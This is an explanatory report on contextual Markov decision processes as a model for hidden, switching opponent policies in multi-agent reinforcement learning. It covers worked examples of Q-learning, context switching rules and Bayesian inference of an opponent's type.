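# Contextual Markov Decision Processes as a Model of Hidden, Switching Opponent Behaviour in Multi-Agent Learning

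## Markov decision processes, contexts, and why other learners make an environment change

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, where each agent's actions affect the others. Warehouse robots, trading programs and video game players are examples. Often an agent cannot see what the others are doing, so the rules of its environment seem to change for no visible reason. A contextual Markov decision process is one way to model this situation mathematically. It extends the Markov decision process, an older model with one decision-maker and fixed rules.

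### One agent, fixed rules

That older model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and fixed transition probabilities. When the agent takes action a in state s, it moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and receives a reward r. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the run ends after any given step.

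Suppose a carrier robot stands at a shelf with a box for the loading dock. Taking the long aisle always gets it there and earns 6 points. Taking the short aisle earns 10 points, but one time in five a sweeping machine blocks the way, and the carrier instead loses 2 points and ends up back at the shelf. The run ends at the dock, and γ is 0.9.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the discounted reward it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Q* is the action value under the best possible policy, so an agent that knows Q* can simply pick the action with the highest Q* in its current state. For the carrier, the long aisle is worth 6. The short aisle brings 0.8 × 10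 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 points on average at the first try, plus a one-in-five chance of trying again one step later. The value V of taking the short aisle from the shelf therefore satisfies V = 7.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V. This gives V ≈ 9.27, which is more than 6, so the carrier should take the short aisle.

That calculation used the probabilities, which a real agent seldom knows. Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, does without them. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), and after each step it corrects one entry:

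Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The first two terms in the bracket form the target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of the best that can follow. The whole bracket is the error in the old estimate, and the step size α sets how much of that error the agent corrects. Suppose α is 0.1 and the table starts at zero. The carrier tries the short aisle, finds it clear and earns 10, so the entry for the short aisle rises from 0 to 1. On a second trip the sweeper is in the way. The target is now −2 + 0.9 × 1 = −1.1, and the entry drops to 0.79. Over many trips these rises and falls average out.

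### Several agents, and what each one sees

So far, the sweeper has been treated as part of the environment. If it also chooses its actions and learns from rewards, the right model is a multi-agent MDP, which Boutilier proposed in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* as a general framework for coordination problems. All agents share the same states, each agent has its own actions, and both the next state and the reward depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all agents' actions. In much of the literature, all agents receive the same reward. The survey *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Su and Lu, 2024) also covers the case in which each agent has its own reward and the aim is to maximise the sum. The carrier and the sweeper fit this second case, since the carrier earns points for boxes and the sweeper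 for clean floor. From here on, "opponent" means any other agent in the environment, including teammates.

Treating the whole group as a single agent that picks the joint action restores an ordinary MDP. However, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and a central controller must be able to observe and command them all. A common compromise is to let the agents share information during training and then have each act on its own.

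*Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Context Modeling Problem* (Li, Bao and Gao, 2025) studies a version of fully decentralised learning in which each agent sees only the state, its own action and the shared reward, in training as well as in use. The setting is meant for cases such as factory robots from different companies, which cannot share action data because of privacy or poor communication links. The simplest method for this setting is independent Q-learning, in which every agent runs the update above on its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment.

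### Why the usual guarantee fails

Now suppose the sweeper learns that the short aisle collects more dust, and begins to spend four steps out of five there instead of one. The carrier's first attempt at the short aisle is now worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4 points on average, and a carrier that keeps using that aisle can expect about 1.43 points in total, down from 9.27. The long aisle is still worth 6, so it is now the better choice.

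The building and the carrier's policy are the same, but the sweeper has changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity. An agent's local dynamics, meaning the next-state and reward probabilities it experiences for its own actions, shift over time because other agents revise their policies. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states the general point that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy and the objective environment stay the same. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), the effect is stronger the less the agents know about one another's policies, which makes full decentralisation the hard case.

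Albrecht and colleagues note that a single learner also has a moving target, because Q-learning corrects one estimate using another that is still changing. But the rules of a single learner's environment stay fixed, so its estimates can converge to the correct values.

The proof that Q-learning converges depends on this. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) makes the dependence easy to see. Its theorem covers an MDP with finitely many states and actions. If the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes for each state and action have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, then the Q-table converges to Q* with probability 1.

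The proof uses the agent's recorded transitions to build an artificial MDP whose optimal values always equal the current entries in the Q-learning table. It must then show that the artificial MDP converges to the real one as experience accumulates. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, the outcome is recorded as 1 if it lands in s′ and 0 otherwise. The artificial probability of reaching s′ is a running weighted average of these records. The Robbins–Monro theorem guarantees that this average converges to the true probability, provided every record has the same expected value. In an MDP this condition holds because P(s′ | s, a) never changes. For the carrier in the short aisle, however, the expected value of "reached the dock" is 0.8 before the sweeper changes its behaviour and 0.2 afterwards, so the average has no single value to approach.

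The learned estimates can instead be wrong for every period. A carrier that gave equal weight to experience from before and after the change would behave as if the sweeper blocked the aisle half the time. It would value the short aisle at about 7.27 points, which is too low for the first period and far too high for the second, and it would keep choosing the short aisle when the long one is worth more. Shrinking step sizes make this worse, because by the time the sweeper's behaviour changes, each new trip may hardly move the estimate. A constant step size keeps the carrier responsive but violates the condition on the squares of the step sizes, so the estimates never fully settle. Many modern systems also train on a store of past transitions, and Jiang and colleagues point out that this store goes out of date as the other agents change their behaviour.

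If the sweeper stopped changing for good, the argument would apply again from that day. The theorem is therefore lost only while the others keep learning, and learning can still succeed without it. Albrecht and colleagues compare independent Q-learning with a central learner on a small foraging task, in which two agents on an 11 by 11 grid collect two items, one of which they must lift together. Each independent agent has 6 actions to explore in a state, while the central learner has 36. The independent agents learned faster, and both methods ended with the best joint plan, which takes 13 steps. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) also acknowledges that independent Q-learning violates the assumption behind the proofs, but reports that it converges in games with a shared reward, because actions that are good jointly keep earning more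 reward there.

The same textbook describes a theoretical analysis of independent Q-learning, with vanishingly small learning steps, in games with two agents and two actions. In some classes of game the learners reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither agent can improve on alone. In others they do not converge, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they can behave chaotically, though with average rewards above the equilibrium level. In general, independent learners have no guarantee beforehand of which outcome they will reach.

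### The 2015 model

The contextual MDP comes from a problem with no rival learners. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) describes a large website that chooses content and advertisements for a visitor it cannot identify, perhaps because there is no cookie or because a child is using a parent's tablet. The visitor's reaction to each page depends on characteristics such as age, gender, location and device. The site observes the reactions but not these characteristics, which stay fixed during the visit.

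Formally, a contextual MDP is a tuple (C, S, A, M(c)). S and A are the states and actions, as before, and C is the set of possible contexts. The function M assigns to each context c an MDP with its own transition probabilities, rewards and distribution of starting states. All these MDPs share S and A, and the context determines which one applies.

At the start of each episode, here a visit, the environment picks a context at random, adversarially or in any other way. In the original model, the context cannot switch until the episode ends. Hallak and colleagues mostly study a small number of contexts that the learner cannot see, and they accept that the learner loses some reward in every new episode before it identifies the context.

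The word "context" comes from contextual bandits, one-step decision problems in which the learner sees some side information before it chooses. It is unrelated to a language model's prompt, though some papers use both senses. *MATE* (Hwang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses "context" for the hidden variable and "context window" for the limited length of input that a neural network can process. Here, "context" always means the hidden variable that determines the rules.

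An agent can perform badly when it cannot see the context. In *Contextual Intelligence*, Biedenkapp describes a toy problem with two actions and two contexts, 0 and 1, in which the reward is 1 if the action differs from the context and 0 if they match. An agent that knows only the state cannot tell which action is better. When contexts differ only slightly, such as by a small change in a robot's mass, one compromise policy can work for all of them. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) makes this distinction between overlapping and incompatible contexts, and adds that an unknown context makes a problem partially observable even when the agent sees the whole state s. The true state is the pair (s, c), and the agent sees only s.

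The general model of partial observability is the partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The agent never sees the state directly, and has to infer what it might be from a history of possibly noisy observations that depend on it. The hidden part may change at every step and may respond to what the agent does. A contextual MDP is a special case in which only one label is hidden, and in the 2015 version that label stays constant. Hallak and colleagues thought the general model too complex for their purpose, and hoped that a constant hidden variable would allow simpler solutions. They also did not want to assume a probability distribution over contexts, as is usual with POMDPs.

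Later work mostly does assume an initial probability distribution over contexts, which lets the agent form a belief, the probability it assigns to each context given its experience so far. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the initial probability of the context multiplied by the probability, under that context, of every transition the agent has seen. Suppose the carrier starts out thinking it equally likely that the sweeper blocks the short aisle one time in five or four times in five, then gets through once in three attempts. The first sweeper would produce that sequence with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032, the second with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. The carrier's belief in the second is therefore 0.128 / (0.032 + 0.128), or 80%. Hwang and colleagues note that when the context is fixed, an optimal policy needs only the current state and the belief, and the order of the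 transitions does not matter. The order does matter if the sweeper may change its habits between attempts, because recent attempts are then better evidence of its current habits than old ones.

Other learners change their behaviour, but Biedenkapp observes that the 2015 definition covers only contexts that are drawn once and then stay fixed. To apply it to a multi-agent problem, one must add a rule for when the context may switch. *In-Context Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* assumes that switches happen only between episodes, whereas Li and colleagues allow them every few steps, or even at every step. Both let the context stand for the joint policy of all the other agents. The carrier therefore faces a family of MDPs, one for each way the sweeper might behave. The rules within each MDP are fixed, and when the sweeper changes its policy, the carrier moves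 from one MDP to another without being told.

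## Writing one agent's task as a contextual Markov decision process

All the MDPs that the carrier might face come from one calculation, which averages the environment's rules over what the sweeper might do.

### Averaging out the other agents

In a multi-agent MDP the next state depends on everyone's actions. Write a_i for the action of agent i, a_−i for the joint action of everyone else, and π_−i(a_−i | s) for the probability that the others take that joint action in state s. Agent i cannot see a_−i. But if it visits s many times, the others' joint actions turn up in proportion to their probabilities, so the chance of reaching s′ is a weighted average:

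P_i(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ π_−i(a_−i | s) P(s′ | s, a_i, a_−i)

The sum runs over all joint actions of the others. The expected reward averages in the same way:

R_i(s, a_i) = Σ π_−i(a_−i | s) R(s, a_i, a_−i)

Li and colleagues build their method on these two equations. DiGiovanni and Tewari, in *Thompson Sampling for Markov Games with Piecewise Stationary Opponent Policies*, use the same average for transitions in a two-player game. For the carrier in the short aisle, the sum has two terms. The sweeper blocks the aisle with probability 0.2, in which case the carrier cannot reach the dock. The sweeper is elsewhere with probability 0.8, in which case the carrier always reaches it. The carrier's overall chance of reaching the dock is therefore 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

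P_i and R_i depend only on s, a_i and s′, so they define an ordinary MDP for agent i. Any policy for agent i that depends only on the state earns the same expected discounted reward in this MDP as in the full environment against those opponents. The best policy in this MDP is therefore the best response, the policy that earns most against the others as they currently behave. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) accordingly conclude in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that single-agent learning algorithms suffice when the opponents are not learning.

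The reduction is exact only if π_−i stays fixed and the others' choices depend only on the current state. Tit-for-Tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, can violate the second condition. In each round of this game, a player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Tit-for-Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If the model has only one state, that state doesn't record the previous move, so no fixed average predicts what Tit-for-Tat does next. If the state includes the last round's moves, Tit-for-Tat is a fixed function of the state, and the reduction is exact.

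The task is still an ordinary MDP if the opponents coordinate with one another, because π_−i is a probability distribution over their joint action and need not split into separate policies. It also remains an ordinary MDP if a sweeper sees the carrier set off and reacts within the same step, although the weights in the sum then depend on a_i as well as s.

### A team game seen from one side

Li and colleagues test their method on a game small enough to work through by hand. Two agents each choose one of three actions, once, and both receive the same reward:

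| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays 1** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent plays 2** | −12 | 6 | 0 |
| **Agent plays 3** | −12 | 0 | 6 |

The game has only one state, so a policy of the partner is just three probabilities. If the partner always plays action 1, the agent's expected rewards are the first column, (8, −12, −12). If the partner plays at random, each entry is the mean of a row. Action 1 is worth (8 − 12 − 12) / 3, or about −5.3, and actions 2 and 3 are each worth (−12 + 6 + 0) / 3 = −2. The same calculation gives the agent's rewards for any partner:

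| Partner's policy | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 8 | −12 | −12 | 1 |
| Always 2 | −12 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Always 3 | −12 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Random | −5.3 | −2 | −2 | 2 or 3 |
| 1 with probability 0.8, 2 and 3 with 0.1 each | 4 | −9 | −9 | 1 |

Each row is an MDP with the same single state and the same three actions. Together the rows are part of a contextual MDP whose context is the partner's policy. An independent learner averages over the rows, as the carrier did over the sweeper's old and new habits. If the partner plays action 1 for a while and then action 2 for equally long, the learner's estimates are (−2, −3, −6). It therefore chooses action 1, which now loses 12 points every time. An agent that kept separate estimates for each context, and knew which context it was in, would play action 2 and earn 6.

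Every possible row is also a weighted average of the three columns of the payoff table, whereas the general definition of Hallak and colleagues allows any collection of MDPs with the same states and actions. DiGiovanni and Tewari use this structure to split the dynamics into a fixed part, the game, and a changing part, the opponent's policy. Their learner knows the game and sees the opponent's actions, so it only has to estimate the policy. A fully decentralised agent of the kind that Li and colleagues study cannot do this because it neither knows the game nor sees the opponent's actions.

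### What counts as a context

The equations allow more than one definition of the context. Li and colleagues mention an estimate of the other agents' joint policy and a representation of the agent's local dynamics. A third option is the joint action that the other agents have just taken.

If the context is the joint action, there are few contexts. The team game has three, one for each column, and the reward within each is certain. However, this context can change at every step even if the partner stopped learning long ago, and the agent can work out which one applied only after it has acted. If the context is instead the joint policy, it stays constant as long as the others do not learn, but some randomness remains within each context and the possible policies form a continuum.

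Defining the context by the local dynamics removes distinctions that the agent could never detect. Suppose a second sweeper joins the first, and either one blocks the short aisle when it is there. If the first blocks one attempt in five and the second none, the carrier's experience is the same as if they swapped roles. The two joint policies are therefore one context, because the carrier could never tell them apart from its own experience and has no reason to. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe a systematic case. In a symmetric game, a player's payoff from a given strategy depends only on how many of the others use each strategy, so the number of players using each strategy can replace the full list of who does what without any loss.

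In the team game, no two partner policies merge in this way. If the partner plays action 1 with probability q, the agent's action 1 has value 20q − 12, which determines q. The value of action 2 then determines how often the partner plays action 2.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues propose a coarser grouping, using an "influence function" that puts beliefs about the opponents in the same group when those beliefs have the same best response. In the team game, action 1 is the best response whenever q is at least 9/19, or about 47%, however the partner divides its remaining choices, so one group could cover every such partner. An agent that used this group would always choose correctly in this game, but the true value of action 1 within the group ranges from about −2.5 to 8. In a longer task, that value would feed into the estimates for earlier states, and an agent could easily make the wrong decision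 about, for instance, whether to enter the game at all.

Contexts that a program learns from data may fit none of these definitions. Li and colleagues gave their method four contexts for the team game and published the values it learned. In one context, the learned values of the three actions are 8.03, 5.96 and 5.95. No partner policy can produce these values, because action 1 is worth 8 only if the partner always plays 1, and then actions 2 and 3 are worth −12. In another context, all three values are between −11 and −12. In the remaining two, the values of actions 2 and 3 are about 0, and Li and colleagues cross out the value of action 1 as unattainable.

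The numbers in the table suggest that the method has sorted outcomes by the size of the reward, into "our actions matched", "we clashed" and "we missed each other". They take the table as evidence that the contexts represent the partner's joint policy, but that reading fits the numbers less well. Outcome labels predict the reward well, but they depend on the agent's own action as well as the partner's. The agent therefore cannot use them to work out what a different action would have earned against the same partner, as a context in the formal sense should allow.

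### Far more policies than contexts

Even a rough list of joint policies soon becomes unmanageable. Rounding the partner's three probabilities in the team game to the nearest 10% leaves 66 policies. If the game had ten states, with a separate choice in each, there would be 66^10 policies, or about 1.6 × 10^18, and each further agent would multiply the number again. By comparison, Li and colleagues vary the number of contexts in their method between 5 and 20.

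Terry and Grammel (2020), in *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes*, raise this as an objection to a related model, the hidden-mode MDP, which Choi, Yeung and Zhang introduced in 2000 in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*. A "mode" is what this report calls a context. Terry and Grammel argue that the model suits multi-agent learning badly because an agent's view of its environment depends on the policies of all the other agents, which makes the number of modes "massive".

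Choi and colleagues did not have other learners in mind. Their main example is lift control in an office building, which might have one mode for the morning rush, one for the evening rush and one for the rest of the day. They assume that there are few modes, usually far fewer than states, which keeps the number of parameters small. They test the model on a traffic-light problem with 8 states, 2 actions and 3 modes, in which cars from both directions must share one lane on a stretch of road. By their formulas, the hidden-mode model of this problem has 393 parameters to learn, and the equivalent POMDP has 1,152. With hundreds of modes, the model would still have fewer parameters than the POMDP, but a learner would need enough data from each mode to estimate its transition table.

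The objection is correct about the number of policies, but a method does not need a context for each one. Some policies produce identical local dynamics, and many more produce nearly identical ones. If the partner in the team game moves one percentage point of probability from action 1 to another action, no expected reward changes by more than 0.2. A learning partner also passes through only a small part of the policy space as it moves from random play to a settled habit. A short list of contexts is therefore an approximation, and its quality depends on how much the rewards and transitions differ between policies that share a context.

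The context can also be continuous instead of coming from a list. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) contrasts the hidden-mode MDP with hidden-parameter MDPs, in which the hidden variable can be continuous. Similar policies can then have similar contexts, and what an agent learns about one can carry over to its neighbours. But the agent can no longer try every context in turn to find the best value, as the method of Li and colleagues does.

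### When the context changes

Choi and colleagues point out that learning in a changing environment is impossible if the changes follow no pattern. A switching rule states the pattern that a method relies on. Ren, Sootla and colleagues (2022) give the most general rule in *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution*, where the probability of the next context can depend on all past states, actions and contexts. Other rules restrict this dependence. In the hidden-mode MDP, for example, the modes follow a Markov chain, so the probability of each next mode depends only on the current mode. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) applies the same idea to wireless networks, where interference and congestion come and go.

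| Switching rule | Opponent it fits | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at the start of an episode, fixed until its end | An opponent that has finished learning, met at random from a population | Hallak and colleagues |
| Changes only between episodes | A teammate that updates its policy after each episode | *In-Context Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* |
| Fixed for stretches, with unknown switch times | An opponent that moves between settled strategies in one long game | DiGiovanni and Tewari |
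| Follows a Markov chain | An opponent that changes strategy at random, whatever the agent does | Choi and colleagues |
| Changes every step or every few steps | Teammates that learn continually while they act | Li and colleagues |
| Depends on the whole history | An opponent that adapts to the agent's past behaviour | Ren and colleagues |

Under both episode-based rules, the agent faces a single context throughout each episode, but the rules differ in how much the last episode helps with the next one. If the environment draws opponents independently from a population, knowing the previous opponent doesn't help predict the new one. A teammate that learns after each episode usually changes only a little, so the old context is a good first guess. Engineers can also ensure that the between-episodes rule holds if all agents agree to update only when an episode ends. This requires a common training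 schedule but no exchange of data, so it may be feasible even for robots from different companies.

DiGiovanni and Tewari require an opponent that switches at unknown times to keep each policy long enough for the learner to notice the change and learn the new policy. They argue that an advanced opponent that already knows the learner well has little left to explore. It has reason to switch only when the learner rejects its attempt to "teach" a policy that benefits the opponent, and it gains nothing by switching too fast for the learner to follow. This argument is plausible for a skilled negotiator but does not apply to a novice that revises its policy after every step, the case Terry and Grammel have in mind when they object that strategies may change constantly.

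A Markov chain suits an opponent with only a few strategies. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues give the example of a player who switches at random among Tit-for-Tat, Pavlov and Bully, three strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If the player adds a fourth strategy, an agent whose model has only three modes will respond badly after most switches.

The chain also determines how the lengths of stays in a mode are distributed. If the chance of leaving a mode is 0.1 at every step, the average stay is 10 steps, but the most likely stay is one step, and a long stay does not make a switch any more likely. An opponent that retrains every thousand steps behaves differently. *Solving Hidden-Semi-Markov-Mode Markov Decision Problems* (Hadoux, Beynier and Weng, 2014) extends the model to semi-Markov modes, where the length of each stay can have its own probability distribution.

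None of these rules specifies how large a change is. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues classify an opponent as adapting slowly if the distance between its successive policies stays below a small bound, and abruptly if no such bound holds. In the team game, a partner that moves one percentage point of probability at every step changes the context each time, but shifts the agent's expected rewards by at most 0.2 per step. A partner that jumps from "always 1" to "always 2" changes the context only once, but lowers the value of the agent's action 1 by 20 points. Ren and colleagues mention the limiting case in which every time step has its own context. No context ever returns, so an agent can learn only if neighbouring contexts resemble each other, and work on this case commonly assumes slow or smooth change.

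Learning opponents also fit awkwardly into Biedenkapp's general scheme for contexts. The scheme separates contexts that the environment imposes, such as gravity or the surface of a path, from contexts that the agent itself drives, such as its battery charge. Imposed contexts stay nearly constant apart from rare jumps, while agent-driven contexts drift smoothly within an episode. A teammate's policy is external to the agent, but it tends to drift like an agent-driven context, and the agent's own behaviour may influence it.

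### When the state and the context together are Markov

An agent that could see the context would want to treat the pair (s, c) as the state of an ordinary MDP. This works if the switching law itself is fixed and the chance of each next context depends only on the current state, context and action. Choi and colleagues give the formula for the simplest case, in which neither the state nor the action affects the switching:

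Pr(s′, c′ | s, c, a) = P_c(s′ | s, a) × X(c′ | c)

Here P_c holds the transition probabilities under context c, and X is the table of switching probabilities.

Suppose the sweeper has a light mode, in which it blocks one attempt in five, and a heavy mode, in which it blocks four in five. After each attempt it changes mode with probability 0.1. If the carrier takes the short aisle while the sweeper is in light mode, there are four possible results:

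- the dock, with the sweeper still in light mode: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- the dock, with the sweeper now in heavy mode: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- back at the shelf, light mode: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- back at the shelf, heavy mode: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

These probabilities add up to 1 and never change, so a carrier that could see the mode would face an ordinary MDP in which "shelf, light" and "shelf, heavy" are separate states. In heavy mode its best choice is the long aisle, worth 6. In light mode its best choice is the short aisle, whose value V satisfies V = 7.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 × (0.9V + 0.1 × 6), which gives about 9.20. The short aisle would be worth slightly more, 9.27, if the sweeper always stayed in light mode, because the sweeper is sometimes in heavy mode when a blocked carrier returns. The real carrier does not see the mode, so it faces the corresponding POMDP.

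Several of the switching rules pass this test easily. One is a context that never changes within an episode, so c′ always equals c. Hallak and colleagues prefer not to merge such a context into the state, because doing so only produces separate chains with no transitions between them. Defining the context as the others' latest joint action also passes if their policy is fixed, because the next context is then a fresh draw from π_−i in the new state, and averaging over that draw recovers P_i and R_i.

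If a rule depends on the clock, the context must include a step counter. For example, if the sweeper changes its policy after every hundredth step, the pair (s, c) alone does not determine when the next change will come.

Opponents that learn are harder to model this way, because their present policy does not determine their next one. Take two partners in the team game that learn by Q-learning with a step size of 0.1 and always choose the action with the highest estimate. One has the estimates (5, 5.1, 0) for its three actions, and the other has (−10, 5.1, 0). Both play action 2, so they represent the same context. If the agent plays action 1, the reward is −12, and each partner lowers its estimate for action 2 from 5.1 to 3.39. The first partner now prefers action 1, while the second still prefers action 2. The same state, context and action have therefore led to different contexts. *The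 world of Independent learners is not Markovian* introduces the notion of "divergent learning paths" to set out formal conditions under which other learners have this effect on an agent's environment.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe any such opponent by a function that maps its history of observations to a policy. For a Q-learner, the current estimates, step size, exploration rate and any past transitions it stores for training contain the relevant part of that history. If the context included all of these, the pair (s, c) would be Markov again. But the context would then be a long list of continuous numbers, none of which the agent can see, and the agent's actions would affect how those numbers change. If the agent had played action 2 in the example, both partners would have earned 6, raised their estimates to 5.19 and continued as before. Choi and colleagues note that when the agent's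 actions can affect the mode, an MDP has to replace the Markov chain that governs the switches.

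## Inferring the hidden context from experience

The agent cannot see the context, but every reward and next state is evidence about it. If the agent knows the possible contexts and the dynamics of each, it can use Bayes' rule to compute the exact probability of each one. Otherwise, it must either discover the contexts from data or settle for detecting that something has changed.

### Updating a belief after every step

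Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, apply Bayes' rule to a fixed context one step at a time. If the agent's current belief in context c is b(c), and it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and moves to s′, it computes

b_new(c) ∝ b(c) × P_c(s′ | s, a) × P_c(r | s, a)

and divides the results by their total, so that the beliefs add up to 1. The other agents' actions do not appear in the formula, because P_c already averages over them.

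Take the team game again, and suppose the partner is one of two types. Type A plays actions 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and type B with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the agent plays action 2, each possible reward points to one action of the partner:

| Reward | Partner's action | Probability under type A | Probability under type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
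| 6 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The agent begins with a belief of 0.5 in each type, plays action 2 and earns 6. Its belief in type B becomes 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1), which is about 0.89. A reward of 0 would have left the belief at 0.5, because both types play action 3 equally often.

Each further reward of 6 multiplies the odds in favour of B by 8, and each reward of −12 divides them by 8. After ten 6s in a row, the odds are more than a billion to one. When the context is fixed, the belief depends only on how many times each reward has occurred, so ten rewards of −12 would then bring it back to 0.5.

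That is the right answer if the partner's type never changes. But suppose the partner switches from type B to type A after round 10. Type A still plays action 2 sometimes, so the agent needs about 14 more rounds on average before it considers the two types equally likely again. Until then it keeps playing action 2, which loses an average of 9 points a round against type A, while action 1 would earn 4.

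### Allowing for a switch

The remedy is to allow for a possible switch before weighing each new outcome. Ren and colleagues prove the general form of this update for contexts that follow a Markov chain:

b_new(c′) ∝ P_c′(s′ | s, a) × Σ X(c′ | c) b(c)

The sum runs over all contexts c that might have applied at the previous step, and X(c′ | c) is the probability of switching from c to c′. The sum predicts the current context, and the factor in front of it corrects the prediction using what happened. Their version uses only next states as evidence. The team game has a single state, so the agent must use the reward instead.

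Suppose the partner changes type with probability 0.1 before each round. If the agent's belief in B is b, its prediction for the next round is 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b). A run of 6s now raises the belief to 0.89, then 0.97, then 0.98, until it levels off at about 0.984. The prediction levels off lower, at about 0.89, because the partner may change before the next round. Even after a long run of 6s, a single −12 therefore cuts the belief to 0.5, and a second cuts it to 0.11.

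Because the agent reacts this quickly, its confidence also drops sharply at times when the partner has not changed. This happens about once in ten rounds with a type B partner, which plays action 1 that often. Confidence returns to 0.89 the next time the partner plays action 6.

The belief reacts more slowly when the agent assumes a lower switching probability. With 0.01 instead of 0.1, the belief can climb to 0.999, and two rewards of −12 in a row bring it down to 0.55. Assuming too low a probability makes the agent hold on to old conclusions, while too high a probability makes it mistake ordinary variation for change.

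Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers use a slightly different switching term in *Learning against sequential opponents in repeated stochastic games*. Their agent plays several games against each opponent drawn from a population and is not told when the opponent changes. During a game, it updates its belief about the opponent's type after each of the opponent's actions. After the game, it takes a weighted average of that belief and its initial probabilities, the prior, with the belief weighted by the probability that the next opponent is the same one. For two equally common types, a 20% chance of drawing a new opponent is equivalent to a 10% chance of changing type, because half of the draws produce the same type again.

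The chance of a switch can also depend on how many games have passed since the last one, which suits an opponent that changes on a schedule. In a test, two players cross a grid on which the learner can reach a goal worth 5 points or one worth 10. A friendly opponent lets the learner reach the 10-point goal, and a hostile one blocks it. The learner considers three models of the opponent: friend, foe, and one built from the observed frequencies of the opponent's actions.

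The opponent changed after ten games, and the learner expected this, give or take one game. Its belief that it faced the friend rose after the first game, stayed steady until the ninth and fell slightly as the expected switch approached. After the switch, its belief shifted to the foe. In a longer run with a change every ten games, the learner took about 100 games to learn the rewards, then reached the 10-point goal against the friend and the 5-point goal against the foe. A learner with a single averaged model of the opponent mostly got only 5 points against each. However, Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers gave their learner the true interval between switches and did not test what happens if its guess is wrong.

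Even an agent that knows the contexts and the switching probabilities perfectly detects a switch late. It learns of the switch only from an outcome that the new context has already produced, so it may choose at least one action for the wrong context. Ren and colleagues prove that such an agent falls short of one that sees the context by at least the total loss from its wrong actions at unrecognised switches.

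### Actions that reveal nothing

In the team game, what the agent learns about its partner depends on which action it plays. Suppose a new type, C, plays actions 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. If the agent plays action 1, it earns 8 when the partner also plays 1 and loses 12 otherwise. Types B and C both play action 1 with probability 0.1, so the rewards have the same probabilities under both, and the agent could repeat action 1 for a thousand rounds without changing the odds it assigns to B versus C. Playing action 2 distinguishes them quickly, because the reward is then usually 6 with B and usually 0 with C.

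This matters most for an agent that is doing well. If its partner has been type A for a long time, the agent keeps playing action 1. When the partner changes, a run of −12s shows that the partner is no longer type A, but not whether to play 2 or 3 next. An agent that thought all three types equally likely before its first −12 would then give type A a probability of 0.1 and types B and C 0.45 each.

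Statisticians call a context identifiable if the available data are enough, in principle, to distinguish it from the others. Here identifiability depends on the agent's behaviour. Kwon and colleagues find that how much the contexts' dynamics differ is also key to learning efficiently when those dynamics are not known beforehand.

An agent can therefore have a reason to choose an action for what it reveals. Shi, Dorothy and Fu (2026), in *C-IDS*, build this into the goal that the agent maximises:

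expected reward + τ × expected information about the context

The information is how much the agent expects its uncertainty to fall, measured in bits. When two contexts are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit. The weight τ determines how much reward the agent will give up for each bit.

Suppose that in one round of the team game, the agent assigns probability 0.5 to type A and 0.25 each to types B and C. Action 1 has an expected reward of −3 points, and action 2 has an expected reward of −3.75. But action 2 is expected to remove 0.62 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.40 for action 1, because it also separates B from C. Action 2 therefore gives 0.75 fewer points and 0.22 more bits on average, so the agent should choose it only if τ is more than about 3.4 points per bit.

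An agent that planned perfectly would not need the extra term, because it would already count the additional reward that knowing the partner's type earns in later rounds. The case for the term is that practical planners often fail to count this reward, and Shi and colleagues have some evidence for this claim.

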